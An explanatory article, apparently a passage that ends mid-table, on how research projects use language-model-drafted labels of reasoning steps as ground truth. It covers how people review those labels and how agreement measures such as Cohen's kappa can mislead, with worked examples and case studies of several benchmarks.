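# Model-drafted labels as ground truth for reasoning annotation, and how people check them

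## What does it mean to treat a model's reasoning labels as ground truth?

Reasoning annotation means labelling text in which a person or a language model works towards an answer. A label may record which step of a solution is wrong, what a sentence contributes to the reasoning, or why the answer is correct. Researchers use these labels to train models, test them and study how they reason. Skilled people take a long time to write the labels, so many projects now have a strong language model draft them and ask people to accept or correct the drafts. Researchers then treat the checked labels as ground truth, the standard against which they judge other labels and other models.

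Take a small case. A shop raises a price of 80 euros by 25 per cent, then cuts the new price by 25 per cent. What does the item cost now? A model's solution runs:

1. A quarter of 80 is 20.
2. The raised price is therefore 100.
3. The cut is as large as the rise, since both are 25 per cent.
4. The shop takes 20 off.
5. The item costs 80 again.

The right answer is 75. A second model annotates the solution and marks step 4 as wrong, and a person then sees the solution with that mark already in place. The person can accept the mark, move it to step 3, or delete it. Step 3 introduces the false idea, and step 4 follows logically from step 3. If the person deletes the mark, the dataset will record the solution as sound.

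The five steps make up a reasoning trace. The model's mark is a draft label, the person is the checker, and the label that remains after checking is the reviewed label. If the person had marked the solution without seeing any model output, the result would be a blind label. A pseudo-label is any model label that a project uses as if it were true, with or without a checker. If a later study scores another system against these labels, they are that study's gold set.

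Which steps should be marked as errors depends on the project's labeling rule. For the same mathematics, annotators would mark step 3 if asked for the first error, but steps 3, 4 and 5 if asked for every false statement.

### Four kinds of target

Whether a step is correct is the labelling target closest to plain fact. Arithmetic settles that a quarter of 100 is not 20, but annotators also mark steps as wrong for reasons that arithmetic can't settle. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to grade candidate steps in maths solutions as valid, minor issue or invalid. "Invalid" covers substantive errors, contradictions of earlier steps, irrelevant steps and steps that nobody can interpret. A label like this is true if it fits both the mathematics and the written criteria, and two competent people can agree on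 the mathematics but disagree about how the criteria apply.

Outside mathematics, step labels depend more on the criteria for what counts as an error. In *MedPRMBench*, a set of medical reasoning chains with a label on every step, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a step as erroneous if it contains a factual medical mistake, uses flawed clinical logic, contradicts the patient's case or skips necessary reasoning. An omission leaves no false sentence to identify. One chain invents a blood-test result at step 5, carries it through steps 8 and 9, and still reaches the correct diagnosis, so a correct final answer doesn't show that the steps are correct. The labels also have a basis besides the criteria, because models inserted the errors into sound chains and software compared the two versions to locate the changes.

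A function label records what a step does in the trace, such as planning, verifying, changing course or concluding. The ground truth for these labels comes from a codebook that trained readers apply consistently. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses seventeen categories in five groups. It finds that the "double-checks" that reasoning models write after reaching an answer are mostly shallow and seldom lead to a real revision. The wording of a step is therefore a poor guide to its category, since a step that opens with "let me check" may check very little. About 16 per cent of the paper's segments carry two categories. *STOP* (2026), which sorts segments of maths traces into five functions, attributes most disagreements between a model and a human annotator to such mixed segments, where either label was reasonable.

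*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) settled disagreements between annotators by majority vote. Three annotators labelled each sample, and the reference label was the one that at least two of them chose. Three samples had no majority, and the researchers counted them as mismatches for the model. This was a cautious choice, but it also shows the limits of the method, because those samples had no reference label for the model to match.

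Subjective categories are even less factual. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had a model tag Polish texts with 24 emotions and attitudes, such as "ironic" or "inspiring". The human annotators received no definitions and were asked only what a text might evoke in a general reader. Whether a text is "inspiring" depends on how a population of readers responds, and two annotators are a very small sample of that population. Some of their disagreement will be human label variation, meaning reasonable differences in which neither annotator is mistaken. Some labels for reasoning traces are subjective in the same way, such as whether a step is convincing or which value a piece of advice appeals to.

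The last kind of target is the free-text rationale, an explanation of why a label or an answer is right. Its statements must be true and support the conclusion, and the conclusion must be correct. Projects often check only whether the conclusion is correct. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), a model predicted a label for each sentence, highlighted the words that justified it and added a short explanation. The researchers kept the cases where the predicted label matched the gold label, which removes explanations of wrong predictions but not bad explanations of correct ones. Comparing a rationale with a single reference text is not enough either. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) point out in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* that annotators may solve one problem by different valid routes, and that a model can reach a correct answer through an invalid derivation.

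### Two origins

Pseudo-labels come from semi-supervised learning, a family of methods for training on many examples when only a few are labelled. A model learns from the labelled examples, predicts labels for the rest, and trains on those predictions without a person checking them. A filter usually removes the least confident predictions first.

Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, applied this to reasoning traces. They started with 200 maths problems with known answers and had a small language model write a trace and an answer for each. They labelled a trace "true" if its answer matched the known one and "false" otherwise, then trained a classifier on these labels to judge traces. The model then wrote traces for 100,000 problems without answers, and the team kept the 2,911 that the classifier accepted with the most certainty. A model trained on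 those and the original 200 solved 30.1 per cent of test problems, compared with 26.6 per cent for training on the 200 alone and 30.6 per cent for training on 3,000 labelled problems.

This works well for reducing the number of labels needed, but it can mislabel reasoning. Kato et al. offer the classifier as a way to avoid assuming that a right answer implies right reasoning, yet they derive its training labels from answers alone. A trace that reached the right answer through a faulty step was therefore labelled "true", and the classifier was trained on it as an example of sound reasoning. He et al. instead keep traces for questions on which the model's repeated attempts agree. Between 91 and 100 per cent of the answers they keep are right, depending on the dataset, but this figure also measures only the answers, not the reasoning.

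Semi-supervised learning can tolerate errors in its pseudo-labels because researchers can check whether the trained model solves more problems with known answers. If it does, the labels were useful for training, even if many were wrong. When the same labels become the gold set, that independent check is gone, and errors in the labels affect every score computed from them.

The practice of having people check machine-drafted labels comes from corpus linguistics, where it is called pre-annotation. The builders of the Penn Treebank, a large body of English text with a part-of-speech tag on each word, ran an automatic tagger first and had people correct its output. The tagger got 7 to 9 per cent of words wrong, but people who tagged from scratch took twice as long, disagreed with one another twice as often and made about 50 per cent more errors than people who corrected its output. These results,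 which strongly support starting from drafts, are the builders' own from 1993. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) reports them.

Fort and Sagot studied what kinds of errors remain after people correct machine-drafted tags. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand. Later they corrected machine tags on the same sentences, half from a tagger with 96.4 per cent accuracy and half from one with 81.6 per cent. With the better tagger, the weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1 to 97.1 per cent. The stronger annotator's accuracy barely changed, from 98.4 to 98.2 per cent, but the errors, which had been scattered when tagging by hand, became more systematic. Typically, a past participle was tagged as an adjective, which was also a common error in the tagger's output. With the poorer tagger, the stronger annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1 to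 95.8 per cent, through mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapsed concentration.

This is thin evidence, since it comes from two people and a few dozen sentences that both had seen before. The distinction still matters for reasoning labels, because scattered errors add noise to a count while systematic errors bias it. If a model regularly labels verification steps as conclusions and checkers don't correct this, a study of the reviewed labels will wrongly find that reasoning models verify little, and a larger dataset will make that finding look more secure. Reasoning labels are also harder to check than the linguists' part-of-speech tags. A checker can assess a tag by glancing at the word in its sentence, but may have to work through the problem to assess the label on one reasoning step.

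### Three practices behind "human-verified"

When a paper describes its labels as "human-verified", or uses a similar term, the term may mean that people reviewed every draft label, audited a sample, or labelled some items without seeing the model's drafts and then compared the two. These checks support quite different claims.

When people review every item in a dataset, they can change any label. Zheng and colleagues had 86 physicians review 14,982 candidate questions, and a second physician checked the first one's work in 98.6 per cent of the records. But a correction entered the dataset only if at least two of three models supported it, and the team dropped 1,600 candidates whose corrections lacked that support. The benchmark therefore probably underrepresents questions on which physicians and models disagree.

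Readers can easily miss that annotators were reviewing drafted labels. Chen and colleagues describe 9,841 of their labels as human annotations and measure their automatic annotation method against expert labels. When describing the annotators, they explain that the same method drafted the labels and the team then corrected them. This can make the method agree more closely with the labels than it would if people had written them without seeing its drafts.

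An audit estimates the quality of a dataset without changing it. For *STOP*, one annotator reviewed 463 pieces of reasoning from 20 randomly drawn traces and chose the same label as the model for 88.9 per cent of them. Any wrong labels outside those 20 traces remain in the dataset. If auditors can see the model's labels, the result is the share of labels they accept, which may be higher than the share they would have chosen on their own.

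A blind comparison removes that doubt. *CausalVerify* (2026), which tests models on causal analyses, used the consensus of several models as its reference. Four models voted on the method used in each of 259 research papers, and three of them also decided the direction of effect. One annotator then labelled 30 of the papers from the originals, without seeing the votes or any model output. The paper used these labels to show how ambiguous the reference set was, but did not change the set. With only one annotator, it could not show how far two people would have agreed.

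The vocabulary doesn't help tell these apart. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, "Human-Verified" refers to a subset of 300 claims that people labelled by hand. The annotator for *STOP* "reviews and labels" pieces of reasoning that already have a model label. That description doesn't make clear whether the annotator could see the model's label.

Langner and colleagues tried two of the practices on a small scale. Their two annotators first corrected the model's labels on 40 text fragments, then worked without them. Labelling without them took about 50 per cent longer, and agreement fell slightly. The team took this as a reason to keep showing the labels for the next 160 fragments. The small drop could also mean that the model's labels had been influencing the annotators. The sample is too small to tell which reading is right.

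### How a checker can go wrong

A checker can let a wrong draft stand or reject a right one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on how people handle AI suggestions, define a rate for each:

- undercorrection = wrong drafts accepted ÷ all wrong drafts
- overcorrection = right drafts rejected ÷ all right drafts

Undercorrection is the share of the model's wrong labels that a checker accepts, and overcorrection is the share of its right labels that a checker rejects. When the model is good, most of its labels are right, so even a low overcorrection rate can add more mistakes than the checker removes. Say a model labels 100 steps as "correct" or "wrong" and 10 of its labels are mistaken. A checker accepts 4 of the 10 mistaken labels, an undercorrection of 0.40, and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones, an overcorrection of 0.10. With only two labels to choose from,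 rejecting one means choosing the other, so the review fixes 6 mistakes and introduces 9, raising the total from 10 to 13.

In general, if a share *e* of the drafts is wrong, *u* is the undercorrection rate and *o* is the overcorrection rate, the share of labels that are wrong after review is *eu* + (1 − *e*)*o*. Review helps only if (1 − *e*)*o* is smaller than *e*(1 − *u*). In the example, the overcorrection rate would have to stay below 0.067. If the model gets 2 labels in 100 wrong and the checker still misses 40 per cent of the errors, the limit falls to about 0.012.

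Computing both rates requires knowing which drafts are wrong, independently of the drafts themselves. Beck and colleagues could compute them because experts had already labelled their tables of greenhouse gas emissions, where clear rules determined the right value. For a subjective category, the rates may have no definite meaning.

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgment, an effect that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. It is easy to confuse with undercorrection, which is measured only by outcomes. A checker who accepts a false mark on step 4 may have been anchored, or may not have known enough mathematics and would have made the same mistake without seeing the draft. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs judgments of comparable items with and without the draft. Anchoring can also persist after a checker changes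 the label. If the real error is in step 1 and the draft marks step 4, a checker who moves the mark to step 3 may still be influenced by the draft.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Where no gold set exists, researchers fall back on agreement between labellers. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that chance would produce:

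κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, defines *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected from the labellers' marginal frequencies, which are how often each labeller uses each label overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two people label 100 steps:

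| | B: "correct" | B: "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "correct" | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: "wrong" | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 steps, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each labels 90 per cent of the steps "correct". If they labelled at random at those rates, both would choose "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the steps and "wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

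The 90 per cent agreement looks good because most steps are correct and easy to agree on. Between them, A and B marked 15 different steps as wrong but agreed on only 5 of those, though the purpose was to find the wrong steps. If B were replaced by somebody who called every step correct without reading it, raw agreement with A would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would also be 0.90, so kappa would drop to zero.

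Similar raw agreement figures can therefore reflect very different levels of agreement beyond chance. In the table below, the chance agreement for the two published comparisons is calculated from their other two figures.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Zheng and colleagues, physicians on steps of corrupted chains | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
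| *Peerify*, automated labels and human consensus | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

*Peerify* has four labels, so little agreement would arise by chance. The medical chains have two labels, but about a third of the steps in a corrupted chain are erroneous, far more than in the worked example. A low kappa can partly reflect the share of erroneous steps, as well as disagreement between labellers. If half of the 100 steps were wrong and the two labellers agreed on 90, with the disagreements split evenly, kappa would be 0.80. The full table of counts is most useful to readers.

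Rare categories cause the same problem when there are many labels. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.811 when they pool all labels (micro) and 0.594 when they weight every category equally (macro), and they attribute the gap mainly to categories with few examples. One of these is causal attribution, where a model works out why an attempt failed, which is among the most important categories to label correctly in a study of reflection.

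Kappa measures how much labellers agree, so it can't show which of them is right. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team blindly sorted 90 items into a taxonomy and reached a kappa of 0.17. Two frontier models from different vendors reached 0.60 on the same items. The models may have applied the taxonomy better than the people did, or they may have learned the same misreading from similar training text. We would expect a higher kappa in either case.

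## How do people check model-drafted judgments of reasoning steps?

People wrote the first large set of step labels without any model drafts. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to maths problems. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores every step of a reasoning trace. They found that it clearly outperformed a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

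Labeling was expensive because there were many steps and each one needed attention. A person can grade a final answer by comparing it with a key, but has to follow the mathematics to grade a step. At 30 seconds a step, 800,000 labels would take one person about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. In medicine, physicians would have to do this work.

Stopping at the first error saves some of this work. Yang, He and colleagues explain in *Beyond the First Error* (2025) that datasets in this tradition use every step of a correct solution, but only the steps up to the first error in an incorrect one. In the shop price example, the labels would end at step 3. This is reasonable if a model never recovers from a mistake, but newer reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, so a sound step can follow a false one.

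Automatic labelling avoids the human hours, but it takes a lot of computing and can give wrong labels. In the usual method, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as right if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. Yang and colleagues ran eight continuations for each of almost a million steps, which took about 23,040 hours of computing on A100 chips. When they labelled 1,000 solutions with two different models, the models gave the same label to only 79 per cent of the steps. The method also labels a false step as right if the model recovers from it and reaches the known answer.

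The remaining option is to have models draft the step labels and people check them.

### Physicians and a ready-made error map

In *MedPRMBench*, models insert errors into sound medical traces, and the draft labels mark those errors. The models also list the steps they changed, but these lists are sometimes inaccurate. Where a list differs from a software comparison of the original and altered traces, Zheng and colleagues use the comparison. The resulting error map lists the steps that should count as wrong and gives each step one or more of 14 error types.

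The comparison shows only that the wording of a step changed, so physicians have to decide whether the change made the step wrong. If a model only deletes a necessary step, the remaining steps still match the original and the software marks nothing. The team discards rewritten traces that have no changed step, so an omission can enter the benchmark only if the model also altered or added some text.

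Each question then goes through four stages:

1. A physician sees the question, the original trace, the damaged trace and the error map, and judges whether the original reasoning is correct and whether the error map is accurate. If the physician accepts the map, it stands. If not, the physician writes a new map, which replaces the draft.
2. A second physician checks the first one's work and corrects it where necessary. There is no third physician to settle disagreements, so the second one's version stands.
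3. If the physicians have corrected anything, the three-model vote decides whether the correction enters the dataset or the team drops the question. The models can't rewrite the correction.
4. For accepted corrections to the original reasoning, a language model rewrites the faulty steps, and software compares the two traces again.

In the second check, physicians corrected 2,735 of 15,982 records (17.1 per cent), and a later spot check of 504 records found no further errors. But the second physician, like the first, was looking at a completed answer, which a colleague had already approved.

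Zheng and colleagues argue that the first physicians did more than confirm the drafts, because these physicians found fault with the original reasoning in 12.2 per cent of records. The rate was 17.7 per cent for traces written by medical experts and 5.3 per cent for traces generated by models. The generated traces may have been sounder, because the team had kept only those that reached the right answer. They may also have read more smoothly, which would make their errors harder to notice. These figures cover only faults in the original traces, so they don't measure how often physicians changed the error map.

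The vote applies only to corrections. If a physician wrongly accepts a draft, only the second physician can catch the mistake. A physician's correct rejection is lost, along with the question, if two of the models disagree. The instructions for votes on the original reasoning increase this imbalance, because under them the models should oppose corrections that seem too strict or a matter of preference. The team wanted to guard against the quirks of individual reviewers, which is a sensible aim when a single physician can replace a whole map. But the vote removed 1,600 questions, about 11 per cent of the total, and a physician had objected to something in every one of them.

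The fourth stage has a weakness too, because a model writes new text after the physicians have finished. In one of the paper's printed examples, about a woman with chronic jaw pain, the trace treated as correct has four steps, and two of them contain only the words "Standard processing applied." A physician who read those steps would hardly have accepted them as medical reasoning. The late rewriting may have introduced them, though Zheng and colleagues don't discuss the example. This is a single case among 13,370 questions, but it shows that a "physician-reviewed" trace can contain text that probably no physician approved.

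Even so, Zheng and colleagues provide good evidence that the review improved the labels. They trained one process reward model on the reviewed labels and another on the unreviewed drafts for the same 6,870 questions, and repeated this with three random seeds. The model trained on reviewed labels found 76.7 per cent of the wrong steps, compared with 70.1 per cent for the other model. It also wrongly flagged at least one step in only 2.1 per cent of error-free traces, compared with 5.6 per cent. The two models were about equally good at locating the first error. The test labels had gone through the same review, so some of the gain may come from learning the reviewers' conventions. This comparison is still more useful than a count of corrections, because it measures how the corrections affected a model trained on them.

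### Two physicians, one draft

To measure reliability, Zheng and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to two physicians each. The pairs agreed on whether a step was wrong for 84.7 per cent of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 0.71), as shown in the earlier table. All 1,000 questions had traces written by experts, so these figures don't cover the model-generated traces in the rest of the benchmark.

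The paper calls these annotations independent and blind. Neither physician saw the other's answers, but both saw the same draft error map, so their labels were reviewed rather than blind in the sense used here.

If a physician accepted the map, the team counted every label in it as that physician's own judgment. Two physicians who accepted the same map would therefore agree perfectly, whether they had independently studied every step or had not read it at all.

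The disagreements are easier to interpret because each step has only two possible labels, so two physicians can disagree only if one kept the draft label and the other changed it. This happened on 15.3 per cent of the steps, or about 880. Each physician therefore changed the draft label on at least 7.6 per cent of steps on average, so the physicians did not simply accept every draft label.

It doesn't rule out a good deal of deference. Suppose that two physicians working without a draft would agree with each other on 75 per cent of steps, and that each would agree with the draft on 80 per cent. Now give them the draft, and suppose that each adopts it without thinking on a random 40 per cent of steps. Their agreement can come about in three ways:

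- Both adopt the draft: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of all steps, with certain agreement.
- One adopts it and the other judges: 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 of steps, with agreement on 80 per cent of them.
- Both judge: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of steps, with agreement on 75 per cent of them.

The total is 0.16 + 0.384 + 0.27, or about 81 per cent. Agreement has risen by six points although nobody has judged any better. These numbers are invented, and the true effect in *MedPRMBench* could be much smaller or larger. *MedPRMBench* could have measured it by having a third group of physicians label the same traces without the error map.

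The 84.7 per cent figure is therefore best read as the consistency of the review process. If another physician reviewed the same drafts, about that share of the step labels would come out the same. The figure doesn't measure how often physicians would have marked the same steps without seeing a draft, which is what readers usually expect from agreement between annotators.

### When two models agree

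Having people check every draft is expensive, even if checking is faster than labelling. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use agreement between models to decide which drafts people should check in *AudioProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,872 traces (23,497 steps) in which six models answer questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. A typical error is claiming to hear a dog bark that isn't in the recording.

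After another model has divided the traces into steps, two models from different companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, label each step separately. They mark it as correct or assign one of six error types, and add a short explanation. Zhao and colleagues chose models with different architectures because two similar models would be more likely to make the same mistake. They then sort the traces into three groups:

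- **Passed:** the models agree on every step and every error type. People audit 200 of these traces, and the others keep the models' labels.
- **Low disagreement:** the models differ slightly. Two people label every trace separately. If they disagree, a third person labels it too, and the trace stays if at least two of the three agree.
- **High disagreement:** the models differ substantially. The team first removes traces with poor reasoning, badly divided steps or unreliable model labels. The remaining ones go through the same procedure as the low-disagreement group.

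Members of the research team did this work. The paper describes their task as "review and correction", which suggests that they could see the model labels. But the list of materials they used includes the recording, the question, the right answer and the steps, but no model labels. If they used only those materials, they labeled the disputed traces blind, which would be a strength of the design.

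The agreement figures from the audit of the passed group compare one human reviewer with another, so they don't show how often the models' labels were right. Two people reviewed the 200 traces independently and agreed on more than 95 per cent of the error positions and more than 85 per cent of the error types. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agreement between the models is a reliable signal. But if both models missed a faint second voice and both people heard it, the people would agree perfectly even though the models' label was wrong. To justify leaving the other passed traces alone, we would need to know the share of model labels that the reviewers would have changed.

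This gap is more worrying because the models are instructed to label a step as correct if they are still unsure, after listening again, whether it misdescribes the sound. Two unsure models will then give the same label, and their agreement will look no different from that of two confident models. Subtle errors of hearing are the most likely to pass in this way, and a trace that passes has only a small chance of reaching a person. The team could have avoided this by allowing a third label, "unsure", and sending every trace that received it to a person.

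### What happens to a benchmark when hard traces are dropped

Both projects remove items that their procedures can't settle. This is reasonable because wrong labels in a benchmark penalise models that get those steps right, and no one can score a trace whose steps run together or whose text repeats in a loop. But the removed items include hard traces as well as broken ones.

Suppose a benchmark starts with 800 clear traces and 200 hard ones. Model A judges 90 per cent of the clear traces and 60 per cent of the hard ones correctly. Model B also gets 90 per cent of the clear traces right, but 75 per cent of the hard ones. On the full set, A scores 84 per cent and B scores 87. If the team drops the hard traces, both scores rise to 90 per cent, and the benchmark no longer shows that B is better at judging hard traces.

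Long traces may be especially vulnerable to three-way splits. When three people label a single step "correct" or "wrong", at least two of them must agree, so a three-way split is possible only if the comparison covers error types or the whole trace. Suppose it covers the whole trace, and each person independently mislabels 5 per cent of steps. All three would then produce different versions of a 5-step trace about 11 per cent of the time, and of a 15-step trace about 53 per cent of the time, because the longer trace gives them more chances to differ. Settling each step separately would keep many of these traces.

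Zhao and colleagues don't report how many traces they dropped, so readers can't estimate how much dropping them changed the benchmark. Half of the remaining traces have five steps or fewer, which may simply reflect how the six models write or how the team divided the text.

Checks on model-drafted annotations can remove a large share of the data. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 break 2,000 questions about images into smaller questions and label the mental function that each one required, such as inference or mathematical reasoning. People could change a function label, but the team discarded the whole breakdown if any of three experts found fewer than 60 per cent of the smaller questions valid. After all the checks, 1,409 of the 2,000 questions were left. A strict rule like this protects the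 quality of what remains, but it risks keeping mainly the questions that are easy for a model to break down.

Selection can also favour certain models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted on corrections to the error maps in *MedPRMBench*, and Zheng and colleagues later tested the same three models on the benchmark. A correction that two of them rejected could never count against them. However, the three did not consistently score higher than other models. Among nine leading models, GPT-5.4 came first, Claude Opus 4.5 third and Gemini 3.1 Pro last. In *AudioProcessBench*, one Gemini model drafted labels and another, Gemini 3 Flash, got the highest score. Gemini 3 Flash was also the only closed frontier model that Zhao and colleagues tested, so its general ability may explain the result.

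The best remedy among these projects is to publish each label's history. Zheng and colleagues release the first physicians' annotations, the results of the second check, the model votes and the reasons for exclusion. Other researchers can then apply a different rule, such as letting physicians overrule the models, and see whether the ranking of the tested models changes.

### Judging the verdict together with its reason

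The checkers in Yang and colleagues' study instead assessed how well models label steps, so that the team could decide whether to trust a model to label a large dataset. Under the team's labelling rules, a step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach counts as right. In the shop example, steps 3, 4 and 5 would be wrong. If the model then wrote "a quarter of 100 is 25, so the item costs 75", that sixth step would be right.

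Annotators with bachelor's or graduate degrees first learned the rules that the models had received. For each solution, they then saw the question, the right answer, the steps, and the model's verdict and rationale for each step. They counted a judgment as accurate only if both the verdict and the rationale were reasonable. For example, if a model correctly marks step 4 of the shop solution as wrong but gives the reason "20 is not a quarter of 80", the judgment counts as inaccurate because the reason is false.

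By this standard, GPT-4o was accurate on 66.8 per cent of judgments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 72.6 per cent and OpenAI's o1 on 96.3 per cent, though all three models are now old. A model's verdicts alone must be at least as accurate as its combined score, and could be much more accurate, so the 66.8 per cent isn't comparable with an agreement rate from a study that looked only at labels.

Requiring a sound reason exposes verdicts that are right by luck. It also gives the checker something definite to verify. If the rationale is that a sum is wrong, the checker can redo the sum. But a rationale can also narrow the checker's attention to one place. A checker who confirms that the sum is wrong may not notice that the error began two steps earlier, and a fluent argument for a false verdict may persuade someone who would have judged the step correctly without it. Yang and colleagues had no group of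 annotators who worked without the model's output, so their study can't show whether the rationales helped checkers more than they misled them.

The team then used o1 to label the training data for a process reward model, and used o1 along with human annotation to label the test set. On that test the new model achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best rival. Part of this lead could come from labelling patterns specific to o1 that appear in both the training and test labels. A result from a standard maths test is more convincing because that test's answer key did not depend on o1. When the reward model chose among 64 candidate solutions to each problem, the chosen answer was right 81.6 per cent of the time, against 77.8 per cent for the best rival.

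### Defaults, disputes and discards

The table lists the rules that determine what a reviewed label means in each project. The two groups of traces in *AudioProcessBench* have separate rows because people play very different roles in each.

| Project | What the checker sees | Default if the checker changes nothing | Who settles disputes | What the team discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Question, original trace, damaged trace and draft error map | The draft map stands | The second physician overrules the first; three models vote on corrections | Questions whose corrections lose the vote |
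| Zhao and colleagues, models agree | Recording, question, right answer and steps, for 200 audited traces | The models' shared labels stand | No procedure described | Nothing at this stage |
| Zhao and colleagues, models disagree | The same materials, for every trace that passes the quality inspection | None, since two people label each trace | A third person | Poor-quality traces and those with three conflicting annotations |
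| Yang and colleagues | Question, right answer, steps, model verdicts and rationales | The judgment counts as accurate | No procedure described | Nothing described |
| Jiang and colleagues | Smaller questions with draft answers and function labels | The draft function label stands | People, where a second model disputes an answer | Whole breakdowns that any one expert finds mostly or partly unsound, below the 60 per cent threshold |

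## How closely do model labels of reasoning match human labels?

Draft labels need less checking when the model agrees more often with careful people. Researchers estimate this agreement by comparing model labels with human ones, and it varies greatly depending on what is being labeled. Models and people nearly always agree on whether two answers are the same. But people often disagree with each other about the purpose of a reasoning step, so a model's agreement with human labels on that question means little without knowing how often people agree.

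### Final answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the software that grades answers to maths problems during training. To find out which of 8,000 answers were right, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each one with the known correct answer. This takes some understanding, because software that follows fixed rules can mark 45° wrong when the known answer is π/4, although they are the same angle. Two people independently judged 1,000 examples, 200 from each of four maths datasets and one general science dataset. The kappa between GPT-4o and the two people averaged 0.93 and ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across the datasets.

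Huang and colleagues average over the two people and don't compare them with each other. The missing comparison hardly matters for this target. If each person agrees with the model on 97 of 100 answers, the two people must agree with each other on at least 94, because each differs from the model on only three.

A smaller model does somewhat worse. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini's grades with human ones on three sets of 1,000 maths answers. The grades matched on 90.9 per cent of algebra questions, 93.4 per cent of olympiad problems and 94.8 per cent of Chinese school exercises. Because the team balanced each set so that about half the answers were right, chance agreement is near 50 per cent and the kappas are roughly 0.82, 0.87 and 0.90.

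Even this level of error can matter when a study measures small differences. Afzal and colleagues used a model's internal activity, before it wrote anything, to predict whether its answer would be right. They tested two models and had people grade the test answers of only one. On the other model's algebra answers, their method predicted 64.7 per cent of outcomes correctly, and a method that read only the text predicted 60.1 per cent. This 4.6-point difference is about half the 9.1 per cent disagreement between GPT-4o mini and people on the first model's algebra answers. Random grading errors would only shrink the difference, but errors that depend on an answer's wording could favour one method. The team advises caution about using such grades for evaluation.

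### Errors in an agent's work

Agreement is much lower when the labeller has to name what went wrong. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, language models that work on a task over many turns and can use tools. GPT-5.6-sol read 2,857 failed attempts and decided whether each of 17 error types occurred. The types include faulty reasoning, mishandled tool output and repeating the same action without progress. Each type has a written definition of when it applies. For example, a wrong final answer counts as a reasoning error only if the labeller can point to the false step.

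Two people separately labelled 60 attempts that the system had recorded as failures. The team then dropped 18 of them, including six whose answers turned out to be right. The remaining 42 attempts gave 714 yes-or-no decisions. The two people agreed on 86.8 per cent of these, with a kappa of 0.47 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.55). The model's agreement with each person averaged 88.0 per cent, with a kappa of 0.54 (0.47 to 0.60). Most error types are absent from most attempts, so the two people would have agreed on about 75 per cent of decisions by chance. Because the confidence intervals overlap, the model seems to agree with each person about as well as they agree with each other.

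The model agreed with one person on 91.5 per cent of decisions and with the other on 84.5 per cent, a large difference that is not visible in the average. It found 75 per cent of the errors that the first person marked, but only 55 per cent of those that the second marked. If the team had hired just one annotator, the model's apparent quality would have depended on which one. This is a risk in studies with a single annotator, such as *STOP* and *CausalVerify*.

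A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so human–human agreement is a useful comparison but not an upper limit. Suppose two people each label 80 per cent of steps correctly as right or wrong, a model labels 90 per cent correctly, and all their mistakes are independent. The two people agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 per cent of the time. The model agrees with each of them 0.72 + 0.02 = 74 per cent of the time.

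### Missing parts of a justification

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) labels whether a model has fully justified a decision under written rules. For example, an insurance claim might be late but have a valid waiver of the deadline, and the policy might not cover the loss. A model that rejects the claim because it is late makes the right decision for a wrong reason. A full justification mentions the waiver and gives the lack of coverage as the reason for rejection.

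The team splits the labelling into two stages. GPT-5.6 Sol first extracts the rules, conditions and evidence a response states, without seeing the reference answers. A program then compares this extract with a list of the grounds the decision requires. Only the first stage needs interpretation, so most disagreements about wording should arise there.

People reviewed 360 responses with the list of required grounds in front of them. Their verdict of "complete" or "incomplete" matched the automatic one for 84.2 per cent of responses. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance and reads much like kappa, was 0.69. Agreement varied with the part of the justification:

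| Part | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 100% | not given |
| Judgment on each condition | 87.1% | 0.73 |
| How the conditions combine | 81.5% | 0.58 |

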